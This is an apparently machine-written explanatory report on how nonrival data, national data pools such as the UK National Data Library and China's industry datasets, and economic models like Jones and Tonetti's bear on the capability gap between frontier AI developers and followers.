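# Nonrival Data and the Gap Between Frontier AI Developers and Others

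## Nonrival data and what counts as a gap between developers

AI developers build their models from data such as web pages, books, computer code, images, and recordings of people at work. Any number of developers can train on the same dataset at once without using it up. Economists call such goods nonrival. By contrast, a chip running one company's training job cannot serve another company at the same time, and an engineer normally works for one employer at a time.

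Because data is nonrival, sharing it seems to require little sacrifice. Many governments are therefore gathering datasets into national collections, and some require private companies to give others access to theirs. They often hope to help followers, which are the firms, universities and state-backed projects that trail the frontier developers. Frontier developers are the few organisations whose models are at or near the highest capability at a given time. People disagree about whether sharing brings the two groups closer together, partly because they use "nonrival" and "gap" loosely.

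### What "nonrival" does and does not mean

The standard account is *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019), which gives the example of data generated by 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles. Unlike a kilogram of rice, which can be eaten only once, those recordings could be used by Tesla and Waymo to train driving software at the same time, and neither company would have less data to work with.

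A nonrival good can still be excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. Each car company, for example, gathers its own recordings and keeps them private. Jones and Tonetti suspect that large datasets are easier to keep private than ideas are. Engineers who change jobs take ideas with them, whereas a firm can encrypt its data and monitor who uses it.

Nonrival data still costs money to produce. Someone had to pay for the cars and sensors that collect driving data, and Waymo set up artificial towns for its test drives. Making another copy costs almost nothing, but the holder can charge for it.

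The recordings may still be of no use to a second company. An essay from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, argues that much data is specific to the firm that collected it. It cites Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor. They concluded that the data would be of little help, comparing the task to rebuilding an office from its furniture. This objection is strong for one website's customer records but weaker for web text or computer code, which nearly all language model developers use for training.

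### Why nonrival data gives increasing returns

Jones and Tonetti write a firm's output as

Y = D^η × L

where L is labour, D is data, and η (the Greek letter eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the importance of data. Suppose a firm with 100 workers and one dataset hires another 100 workers and gives them a copy of the dataset. Output doubles. The firm needed a second set of workers but no second set of data. If data were rival, as forklifts are, the new workers would have had to share the old stock, and output would have less than doubled.

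Now suppose that the firm also doubles its data by recording twice as many miles. Output rises by a factor of 2^(1+η), which is more than two, so there are constant returns to labour alone and increasing returns to labour and data together. The gain beyond doubling is modest for the values of η that Jones and Tonetti consider plausible. With η between 0.03 and 0.10, doubling both inputs multiplies output by between 2.04 and 2.14. Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp, however, treat data as a way to reduce forecast errors, which suggests a limit to how much more data can help. Jones and Tonetti suspect that broad use of data would still have benefits under such a limit.

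Increasing returns matter for competition because a firm with many customers collects more data, which makes each of its workers more productive. A small rival cannot match that productivity by hiring more workers. Sharing the data would let the rival use it without having the customers, though the large firm may also use it.

### Where nonrivalry runs out

AI training data fits the textbook description of a nonrival good less well than driving data does. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) call data nonrival in principle but argue that contamination and overuse make it rival in practice.

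Some contamination comes from AI-generated text, which developers now collect along with other web pages. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) limited its web data to documents archived before 2023 to reduce the amount of this text in its experiments. Training on the web doesn't use it up, but the combined output of developers' models can make it less useful for everyone. Shared data can also be poisoned when someone plants harmful examples, which then reach every developer who trains on the collection.

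A benchmark, a set of test questions with known answers, loses its usefulness in another way. Once the questions leak into training data, a model can recall the answers, so its score no longer measures ability, even though all the questions still exist.

Data also loses value as it ages, as recordings of a junction do when the city rebuilds it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count ageing among their contamination effects, but it is an odd kind of rivalry because it would happen even if nobody used the recordings.

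The scarcity that matters most for competition is created deliberately. In 2024 News Corp licensed its news archive to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years, a deal Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list as exclusive. Most licences are non-exclusive. Reddit, for example, sells Google access to its users' posts for about $60 million a year and can still sell the same posts to others. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas hold that exclusivity commands a higher price, but these two deals can't show this, because they cover different kinds of text and the non-exclusive one brings in more per year. Website owners have also begun to restrict automated collection of their pages, which makes once-open data excludable. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) proposes a way to process data before sharing it so that only recipients the holder chooses can benefit.

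### Pools, mandates and markets

Organisations can share data through markets, mandates and pools, which differ in who decides. In a data market, the holder decides and sells access at a price that suits it, as Reddit does. A sharing mandate removes that choice by legally requiring a private data holder to give others access, as a law would if it obliged a dominant search engine to hand its query records to competitors. In a data pool, several holders' datasets become available to many users under common rules. The Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures, works much like this. A pool can draw on donations, public money or data obtained through a mandate, so the arrangements overlap in practice.

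Data markets, pools and mandates each have a weakness. A buyer in a data market cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it makes copying possible, so sellers show little and buyers distrust what they cannot see. Single licences can also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which followers can seldom pay. A pool may be open to leaders as well, unless its organisers reserve it for followers. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* reports a finding by Krämer and Shekhar that mandates can spur innovation through competition but weaken the established firm's own reasons to innovate, because it loses its exclusivity.

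### Scaling laws

How much a model gains from more data is a question that researchers have measured. A scaling law is a regularity that lets a developer predict a model's performance from computing power, data and model size. Researchers find one by training many small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to larger sizes. They usually measure performance as loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Two early papers now count as history. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of each input. Where data is the limit, loss is proportional to D^(−0.095), so each doubling of the data cuts it by about 6%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

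L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending extra computing power mainly on larger models. Part of the disagreement came from the 2020 method, which used one fixed training length for every model and so made shorter runs on less data look worse than they need be. In the 2022 formula data has a term of its own. More data therefore does nothing for the part of the loss that comes from too small a model, and a follower who cannot afford a large model runs into that limit.

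Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their conclusion, had 20 training tokens per parameter. By August 2025, recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had about 20 times as many, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research organisation Epoch AI. Computing power has grown much faster than the supply of good human text, and Roberts and colleagues treat a shortage of data as normal in frontier training. One response is to have a language model rewrite existing documents. When Roberts and colleagues fixed the supply at 5 billion tokens, models of up to 3 billion parameters did better on a mixture that included rewrites than on the original text alone.

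In *Universal scaling law* (2026), Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta extended scaling laws to forecast an entire training run, and test scores as well as loss. Using runs with models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout training. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shape, with gains that start slowly, speed up and then level off. Forecasts for reinforcement learning don't reach as far. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), they were highly reliable up to twice the computing power in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

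### Four measures of the gap

A scaling law describes one developer's model, so comparing two developers requires a measure of the gap between them. At least four such measures are in use.

The absolute gap is the leader's score minus the follower's. For example, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the absolute gap was 10.5 points.

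The relative gap is a ratio between follower and leader. It can be calculated from the share of tasks each model fails, because that share has a natural zero. If the leader fails 10% of a set of tasks and the follower 30%, the follower fails three times as often. The index has no natural zero, so dividing 152 by 162 gives a meaningless ratio.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap in months, from when a proprietary model first scored at least as high as the follower's model to when the follower's model was released. The choice of test can halve this lag. On Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its level in November 2025. On Artificial Analysis's index, the same model was only 3.4 months behind, even though the best proprietary model was well ahead of it, at 60 points to 51.

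The size of the gap can also depend on which followers and which field are measured. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in October 2026.

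A developer's market share, whether of sales or use, depends on customers as well as capability. MIT Sloan reports research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many models. In 2025 open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, yet they processed only about 20% of the tokens. By June 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz put the open-weight share there at 69.1%. Open models gained this share even though Epoch AI's estimate of their lag grew from three months to four over much the same period. The size of the swing is uncertain because the two share figures come from different counts, and OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *State of AI* (2026) also finds that closed models keep the high-value tasks while open ones take high-volume, cheaper work, so a model's share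 of tokens can differ from its share of revenue.

A single policy can also move the measures in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data pool helps both sides:

| | Before the pool | After the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the leader fails | 10% | 5% |
| Tasks the follower fails | 30% | 20% |
| Absolute gap | 20 points | 15 points |
| Relative gap (follower's failures ÷ leader's) | 3 | 4 |

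The follower has gained more points than the leader, so the absolute gap has narrowed. But the follower now fails four times as often as the leader, up from three times, which may determine which developer a customer who needs reliability chooses.

Lag can also change while the absolute gap stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a developer 7 points behind has a lag of six months. If shared data doubled everyone's pace but left the 7-point gap unchanged, the lag would shrink to three months. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) and *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) both describe competition in which every firm that joins an exchange makes better predictions but some firms still lose market share, because customers compare firms with one another.

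Views on how sharing data affects the gap fall into three groups. One is that sharing narrows the gap, because followers gain most from data they could not have collected themselves. Another is that sharing widens it, because frontier developers have the computing power and staff to get more out of the same data. The last is that sharing hardly matters, because a shortage of something other than data holds followers back.

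## National data platforms and who may use them

How a data pool affects the gap between frontier AI developers and others depends first on who may use it. The UK, China, the European Union and the United States have all started national programmes, with very different admission rules.

### The UK National Data Library

The National Data Library is the British government's website for finding public sector data. The Labour Party promised it before the 2024 general election, and the government has since put over £100 million into the programme. It is a new version of data.gov.uk, an open-data site that dates from 2010. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) explain in *The National Data Library* that their team links to data on other public bodies' websites and does not hold it centrally. The listings range from coastal erosion to immigration statistics. The library lists only non-personal, aggregated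 data, according to *Faster support for children to get school ready*, a government press release.

Official sources disagree about when the National Data Library launched. The government's page on its outside advisers, *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026), gives June 2025. That date must be wrong, because the government's progress update of January 2026, *National Data Library* (2026), still described the library as something to create. It is probably the date of the funding announcement, which *Platforms to share and use data* lists under June 2025. The journalist James O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, reports that the government renamed data.gov.uk on the day it launched a project on early childhood. The press release for that project is dated 5 June 2026, so the library opened under its own name that day.

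The project, called the Early Years Kickstarter, began in Leeds, in Hammersmith and Fulham, and in the Liverpool City Region. It explores how health visitors, teachers and childcare providers could share what they know about a child who needs help before starting school. The project has little to do with the National Data Library, although Wray, in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, reported the two as one launch. O'Malley found no real connection beyond the theme, and teachers and doctors will not exchange records through the library. The government had already started five other kickstarters by January 2026. Two of those matter more to AI developers. One explores how to prepare the National Archives' legal data for AI systems, and the other looks at offering weather data from the Met Office, the national forecaster, together with AI tools and computing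 time.

Responsibility for the library has since moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Government Chief Data Officer in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The expert advisory group ended in September 2026, a year after it began. Its members came from industry, universities and civil society, and their role was only advisory. Aimee Smith, the Chief Data Officer, had co-chaired the group and so already knew its advice. The government says it will still consult outside advisers, but no longer through a standing group.

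Anyone may use the UK's National Data Library, as the minister Stephanie Peacock confirmed in October 2026 in a written answer titled *Research* (UK Parliament, 2026). Members of the public, researchers and commercial developers can retrieve most datasets immediately without approval, but for a few they need a licence from the body that publishes the data. Most of the content is under the Open Government Licence, according to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*. That licence is worldwide and free of charge, so OpenAI has the same rights to the data it covers as a start-up in Leeds.

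It is harder to find out who uses the library. Peacock was replying to the Conservative MP Ben Spencer, who had asked how many datasets the library had opened to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. She reported over 80 new collection pages and over 46,000 other listed datasets, without separating researchers from developers. She gave no waiting time because the government does not track the exchanges between organisations.

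The price could also change. In October 2025 Ian Murray, then a minister in the science department, told MPs that a framework for valuing and licensing public data would be ready by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). When O'Malley asked him in June 2026 whether he had a rule for deciding which data to give away and which to sell, Murray replied, "No, not yet", and added that he wanted as much of the data as possible to be open.

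The library team cannot make other public bodies publish anything. Its October 2026 roadmap (National Data Library, 2026) excludes hosting data, running exchange tools and mandating publication. O'Malley calls this lack of power perhaps the biggest missed opportunity of the launch. He contrasts it with the early 2010s, when the Government Digital Service could block other departments' digital spending and so bring their websites into line.

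More valuable British data sits in controlled collections. The Health Data Research Service, which has up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, is meant to become a single secure point of access to health datasets. The government expects it to be fully operational in December 2030. In *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), the service announced eleven research projects, together worth £7.2 million, that use National Health Service data. Researchers can already run AI models on genetic data inside the Genomics England Research Environment, a secure cloud platform that also supplies computing power.

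### China's plan for industry datasets

On 8 June 2026 China's National Data Administration, which coordinates data policy, published its final plan for high-quality industry datasets. These collections of processed data, which developers can use directly to train AI models, cover manufacturing, farming, energy, finance, health care and many other sectors, along with newer fields such as self-driving vehicles and robots. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) connects the plan to AI Plus, China's strategy for bringing AI into the whole economy. Like the UK library, the programme covers many sectors, but its datasets are made for training AI and most will probably cost money.

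People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) summarises the plan's six actions in English. The details below come from the Chinese text in Yicai (2026), a business news outlet.

1. **Supply.** Companies that lead a supply chain build datasets with their suppliers and customers and open them to their industry, while public bodies contribute government data.
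2. **Labelling.** Seven pilot cities develop businesses that label data, and specialists label the material that requires expert knowledge.
3. **Quality.** The state writes national standards and sets up a single evaluation that the whole country accepts.
4. **Use.** Developers put the data to work in products, and data from those products improves the next version of the models.
5. **Management.** A national system links the catalogues of datasets while the data stays where it is.
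6. **Value.** Holders list datasets on data exchanges (state-sanctioned marketplaces), sell subscriptions and use datasets as security for loans. They may also price data by the token.

By the end of 2028, the administration wants "a number of" datasets that users have tested in practice, along with model applications, data companies, tools and standards, but it gives no figures. Its November 2024 plan was more specific, setting a target of over 100 trusted data spaces by 2028 (National Data Administration, 2024). A trusted data space is a network whose members share data under agreed rules.

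The administration had consulted on a draft in April 2026, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026). Three changes between the draft and the final text affect who can get data:

- The draft would have widened fair use, the part of copyright law that lets people use protected works without permission. The final plan calls instead for better rules on authorising such use and sharing the revenue.
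- The final plan names small and medium-sized firms along the supply chain as beneficiaries when leading companies open their datasets.
- The final plan also promises a mechanism for moving datasets across borders safely.

The first change probably makes copyrighted text more expensive, which hurts small developers most. The second should help small developers. The third might one day help foreign developers, but the plan's provisions on trade and cross-border flows neither admit nor bar them.

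Most users will probably have to pay. The administration wants a market where companies expect to pay for data, and it encourages trading data for other data or for models. Charities and intermediaries may also release basic datasets free to the public. The exchanges also let the government audit and track data flows, according to *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. The foundation also expects the state to use the datasets to strengthen its police and its social credit system, which rates the trustworthiness of people and companies. The plan's list of sectors includes both public security and social credit.

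### The European Union and the United States

The European Commission proposed common European data spaces in its February 2020 data strategy, covering nine fields including health, energy, farming and transport. As in the Chinese version, the data stays with its holders, and members exchange it under shared rules. Each space can set its own terms, so the EU has no single rule for who may join.

Health data has the most detailed terms, set by the European Health Data Space Regulation, which came into force in March 2025. Any person or company may apply to a national authority for a permit to use health records for purposes that include training and testing health-related AI. Users work on the data inside a secure computing environment, may take out only results that do not identify anyone, and pay fees that reflect the authority's costs. A country outside the EU can join the network if it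 gives EU users access to its own health data on equivalent terms. For most kinds of data, these rules do not apply until March 2029.

The Commission's Data Union Strategy, published in November 2025, focuses mainly on AI. It plans data labs that would connect the data spaces with the EU's AI factories. The factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where European start-ups and small companies can get free computing time.

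US President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific datasets with the national laboratories' supercomputers, so that researchers can train AI models for science. It gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

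The department brought in frontier developers early, announcing agreements in December 2025 with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. These were memoranda of understanding, which record an intention to work together but do not in themselves give a company any data. Outside partners with access must meet common rules on cybersecurity, classified information, privacy and export controls. The export controls are likely to affect foreign developers most.

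The US also has an older pool of data for medical research, the All of Us programme run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In June 2026 NIH released data from more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes linked to nearly 482,000 health records (NIH, 2026). NIH calls this the largest database of its kind in the world.

### National libraries' text

Language model developers have more use for long, edited text than for traffic statistics, and national libraries hold a great deal of such text. In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians asked each European national library about its text datasets and how they relate to AI models (CENL, *Text Datasets and AI Models*, 2026). Its broad definition of a text dataset included bulk downloads and controlled arrangements that let a computer process many texts at once. The conference also expected many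 libraries to have noticed bots copying text from their websites, sometimes slowing the sites down. Some library text therefore reaches AI developers whatever terms the library sets. Lu, Ridge and colleagues (2026) published early results in September in *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries*, and a white paper is due to follow.

Copyright limits how much of its collection a library can share. In 2021 the National Library of Norway trained a language model, NB-BERT, on its digitised collection, which included works still in copyright. It published the part it could legally share as the Norwegian Colossal Corpus, about seven billion words that anyone can download. Most of the corpus is open to commercial use, but the online newspapers are not. A frontier developer can therefore use the open part on the same terms as a Norwegian start-up, and neither can download the library's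 copyrighted books.

The British government announced a pilot Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where AI developers could buy licences to digitised cultural collections, according to techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data*. The institutions taking part included the National Library of Scotland and the Imperial War Museums, and the government aimed to have a pilot platform running by summer 2026. Developers would buy data rather than draw on a shared pool, so what each could get would depend on its budget.

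### The access rules compared

| Programme | Data | Who may use it | Price and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Data Library | Links to non-personal public sector data | Anyone, in any country | Mostly free under an open licence; a few datasets need the publisher's licence |
| China's industry datasets | Data from industry and government, prepared for AI training | Firms in the same industry and buyers on data exchanges; no stated rule on foreign developers | Mostly paid or swapped; some free public-interest datasets |
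| European Health Data Space | Health records from EU countries | Permit holders; non-EU countries may join if they offer equivalent access | Cost-based fees, approved purposes and a secure computing environment |
| US Genesis Mission | Federal scientific datasets | National laboratories and approved partners, US frontier developers among them | Agreement with the Department of Energy; security and export rules |
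| Norwegian Colossal Corpus | About seven billion words of text | Anyone, in any country | Free; no commercial use of the online newspapers |

### Pools for followers and pools for everyone

Few of these programmes keep frontier developers out. The UK library and the Norwegian corpus are open to everyone, and the Genesis Mission signed up several frontier developers within a month of its launch. Under the EU's health rules, permits depend on the applicant's purpose, so a large company can get one if its project is acceptable.

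The EU's AI factories give the clearest support to domestic firms behind the frontier, because they offer small European firms computing power that leading companies already have. The planned data labs would also offer them data. In China, the administration encourages leading companies to open their data to smaller firms in the same supply chain but does not require it, and a company may not want to share useful data with a potential rival.

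Whether a data pool helps followers also depends on whom they are following. Chinese developers as a group trail American ones, so a Chinese data exchange that sells only to Chinese buyers helps followers in the world market. Within China, though, the exchange serves large developers such as Alibaba at least as well as small ones, because the large ones can afford more datasets.

The most open pools also tend to hold the data that is easiest to get elsewhere. The UK library mostly lists files that public bodies already publish on their own websites, so a frontier developer could have collected them without it. Health records, factory data and copyrighted books are much harder to obtain, and their holders require permits, payment or security checks. A developer behind the frontier would gain most from these collections, but it may lack the money and staff to meet the holders' conditions.

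### What governments have delivered

The UK library has delivered a better catalogue. In June 2026 its team tested 250,260 links from 51,203 datasets and found possible errors in 89,217 of them. By November the team had removed 60,818 broken links and fixed others, cutting the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. This helps anyone looking for public data, but it adds little for AI developers to train on. The team is now rebuilding the search function and moving the site to newer technology. The roadmap includes helping users with data that is not already open, but only as a long-term aim, not a confirmed commitment.

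China's national plan is six months old, but some local work started earlier. The Shanghai Data Bureau (2025) invited proposals for pilot datasets and tools in autumn 2025, with applications due by 31 October. Each project runs for two years, so most should finish no earlier than late 2027.

Researchers can already work with data from the All of Us programme and the Norwegian library, both of which started years before the current wave of national AI plans. The EU's permits for health data will not be available for more than two years, and Britain's health data service will not be fully running for another four.

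## The case that broad sharing narrows the gap

The main argument that shared data helps followers catch up is that the same amount of extra data matters more to a developer that starts with little. Economists have also modeled why companies keep data to themselves and what happens to a market when they do.

### A pool that adds the same amount to everyone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader holds 8 units of data, a follower holds 1, and both have the same number of workers. A government then opens a pool of 10 units that neither firm had before. The leader now has 18 units and the follower 11, so the leader goes from having 8 times as much data as the follower to having about 1.6 times as much.

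The gap in output is smaller than the gap in data. In the formula Y = D^η × L, the exponent η sets how much extra data raises output, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.06 in their main example. At that value, a leader with 8 times the follower's data produces 1.13 times the follower's output. After the pool opens, the ratio falls to 1.03, because the follower's output grows by 15% and the leader's by 5%. The absolute gap also narrows.

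Jones and Tonetti arrived at 0.06 partly by guessing that data accounts for no more than 5% of the economy. They also cite Joel Hestness and colleagues, who measured how fast error rates fall with more data in tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and found exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. Those exponents equal η only if halving a model's errors doubles its productivity, which need not be true. The same pool has these effects at different values of η:

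| η | Leader's output ÷ follower's, before the pool | After the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| 0.35 | 2.07 | 1.19 |

The pool narrows the gap in every row, but when η is low, the data gap was small to begin with. If 8 times the data gives a lead of only 13%, sharing data can remove at most that much, and any lead beyond it must come from something else.

The effect also depends on how much of the pool each firm already has. If the leader had already collected 5 of the 10 units, it would end with 13 units to the follower's 11, and the gap would narrow further. If both firms already had everything in the pool, sharing it would change nothing. That may be true of much of the UK's National Data Library.

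In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, too, extra observations are worth more to small firms than to large ones, possibly because predictions improve less with each additional observation. The paper also proves that competitors can always find an arrangement that benefits all of them, perhaps with partial or unequal sharing. This raises the question of why companies so seldom share data.

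### How firms learn from each other's customers

The full model in Jones and Tonetti begins with where data comes from. Every sale creates one unit of data as a by-product, as every trip in a Tesla records some driving. A firm's data is a weighted sum of what its own customers generate and what other firms' customers generate:

D = αxY + (1 − α)x̃NY

Y is the firm's output, and so the amount of data its customers generate. N is the number of firms, all of the same size. The firm uses a share x of its own data and a share x̃ of everyone else's. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of a firm's own data relative to other firms' data, and Jones and Tonetti set it to one half.

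N appears only in the part of the formula that covers other firms' data. If x̃ is zero, a firm learns only from its own customers and gains no data when more firms enter the economy. If x̃ is above zero, each new firm adds to the data that all the others can learn from. Jones and Tonetti call this an additional scale effect.

If 100 firms each use all their own data but share none, each has 0.5Y of weighted data. If each can also use half of everyone else's, it has 25.5Y, or 51 times as much. A more productive firm also sells more and so records more data. Substituting the formula for D into the formula for output accounts for this feedback, which raises the exponent on data from η to η/(1 − η), or from 0.06 to 0.064. With the same workers, each firm then produces about 29% more than without sharing.

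The size of the group that shares also matters. If every firm sells its data to ten others, the extra scale effect disappears because the number of buyers doesn't grow with the economy. If every firm sells to a quarter of the others, the effect remains. In the main example, income per person grows by 0.79% a year with broad sharing and 0.67% when the law forbids data sales. An open pool would therefore be more valuable in the long run than a closed group of fixed size.

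The same reasoning applies to countries. In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if China required its firms to share data with one another and the United States did not. Such a policy might help Chinese firms as a group compete with American ones without changing the gap between large and small firms in China.

### Why firms hoard

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every firm would be more productive if all of them sold their data widely, but each seller also helps its rivals. The yearly rate of creative destruction, in which a rival displaces an established firm, is 0.2 × x̃², where x̃ is the share of its own data that the firm sells. A firm that sold all its data would face a rate of 20% a year and could expect to last five years, while one that sold a tenth would face a rate of 0.2%.

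A firm therefore sells data until the income from selling slightly more just covers the extra risk. The online appendix by Jones and Tonetti derives this condition, which with the numbers of the main example becomes

0.98 × p × Y = 0.4 × x̃ × V

where p is the price of a unit of data and V is the market value of the firm. The left side is the extra income. The factor 0.98 allows for the slight fall in price as the firm sells more. The right side is the extra expected loss, which grows with x̃, because each further sale is more dangerous than the last. Firms that have a lot to lose stop early.

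Society loses little when a rival displaces a firm. Jones and Tonetti explain in an article for general readers that the knowledge of how to make the product survives and only the owner changes. A planner who wanted the best result for everyone would ignore the shareholders' fear of displacement, but the firm acts on it and sells much less data than the planner would choose.

Consumers have no market position to defend, so if they owned the data about themselves, they would weigh their privacy against the price and sell to every firm that paid. They would still sell slightly less than a social planner would choose, because firms with market power offer too little for data.

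This result further assumes that consumers in the model cannot promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, an established firm would pay them for exclusive access, and the data would be used no more widely than before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the cost of selling must also be low. It interprets India's Account Aggregator framework, which lets people share their financial records, as an attempt to reduce that cost.

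Some firms share data voluntarily. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* cites Chen and Keppo's finding that firms are more likely to share when their data is complementary or the market is uncertain, because growth of the whole market can then outweigh the lost advantage. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) models a small specialist whose market a large technology company is entering. The specialist gives the large company its data for free. The large company then relies on the specialist's customers as a source of data, so it competes less aggressively. Both firms earn more, but their customers can be worse off because prices are higher and the firms invest less in innovation. Since the data in this case moves from the smaller firm to the larger one, voluntary sharing does not necessarily narrow the gap.

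### What hoarding costs in the model

Jones and Tonetti compare four ways of deciding who may use data. The welfare column gives welfare as a percentage of the best possible outcome, so 92.5% means that people are as well off as they would be in that outcome with 7.5% less consumption.

| Who decides | Data sold to other firms | Firms per million workers | Displacement rate per year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
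| A planner | 56% | 1,002 | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 955 | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 867 | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| The law forbids data sales | 0% | 843 | 0% | 39.6% |

Broad use of data goes with more and smaller firms. The average firm has 848 employees when consumers own the data and 953 when firms do. Established firms are also much less secure when consumers own the data. They can expect to keep their markets for about 21 years, at a displacement rate of 4.8% a year, compared with about 300 years, at 0.3%, when firms own it.

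These figures come from the September 2019 working paper, and the central one is nearly the same in the published article. According to a summary by the American Economic Association (2020), firms would sell competitors 25% as much data as consumers would, compared with just over 26% based on the working paper's figures of 13% and 49%. In the published abstract, Jones and Tonetti still conclude that consumer ownership can come close to the optimum.

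The exact percentages depend on the inputs. In a draft from October 2018, Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.08 and made products easier to substitute for one another. Firms then sold 16% of the data when they owned it, and welfare was 89% of the optimum. When consumers owned the data, they sold 59% and welfare was 99% of the optimum. The fear of displacement has a much larger effect. The later paper represents it with a constant, which it sets at 0.4 and varies between 0.02 and 0.99. At 0.02, the paper's formula implies that firms would sell about 57% of their data, roughly what the planner wants. Hoarding is therefore a serious problem only where selling data actually endangers the seller.

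Consumer ownership of data did better than firm ownership for most of the parameter values that Jones and Tonetti tried. With η at 0.06, it raised welfare by 5.5% on average and never lowered it by more than 0.2%. They warn that their example is an illustration, not an estimate for the US economy.

The model is weaker evidence about gaps than about welfare. Jones and Tonetti assume that selling data raises the rate at which challengers displace established firms, and they admit that this link is somewhat mechanical. Their result that established firms last a much shorter time when consumers own the data follows from that assumption.

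The larger number of firms also depends on the rates assumed in the example. A higher displacement rate makes an established firm less valuable but gives newcomers more markets to take over. The second effect is larger only because people in the example discount the future at 2.5% a year while the population grows at 2%. If the discount and population growth rates were almost equal, consumer ownership and firm ownership would support almost the same number of firms.

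### One dataset, two unequal bidders

All the firms in that model are identical, so it contains no leader and no follower. Dong, Elzayn and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games*, start with two firms that hold different amounts of data. Each trains a model on its data and offers the same service, and more data means fewer errors. Customers stay with a service until it makes a mistake and then switch. The leader's market share is

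m₁^b / (m₁^b + m₂^b)

where m₁ and m₂ are the amounts of data that the leader and the follower hold. The exponent b combines how fast errors fall with more data and how strongly customers react to errors. Because customers notice mistakes rather than successes, small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal. A service that is right 99.99% of the time takes 99% of the market from one that is right 99% of the time.

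A seller then offers a new dataset at a fixed price to only one firm, and a coin toss decides if both want it. With the earlier numbers (8 units for the leader, 1 for the follower, 10 in the new dataset, and b equal to 1), the leader starts with 89% of the market. Getting the dataset would raise its share to only 95%, but if the follower got it, the follower's share would rise from 11% to 58%. The leader would pay little for the data itself but a lot to keep it from the follower, so both firms try to buy it unless the price is very high. Each then has an equal chance of getting it, and the leader's expected share is 68%.

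Dong and colleagues work out every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own choice. At low prices both firms try to buy, and at very high prices neither does. In between, either outcome can occur, or each firm may bid with some probability, with the follower bidding more often. The leader's expected share does not rise in any of these equilibria, and when neither firm buys, the shares stay the same. The leader's share would rise only if it were certain to bid and the follower certain not to, which is never an equilibrium. The firms sometimes end up in a race that leaves both worse off than if neither had bid.

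An expected share is an average over coin tosses, though, and in half of them the leader in the example ends up with a 95% share. A shared pool avoids this randomness. Dong and colleagues also consider a seller who lets both firms buy, and market shares still become more equal. In the example, the leader would have 18 units to the follower's 11, for a market share of 62%.

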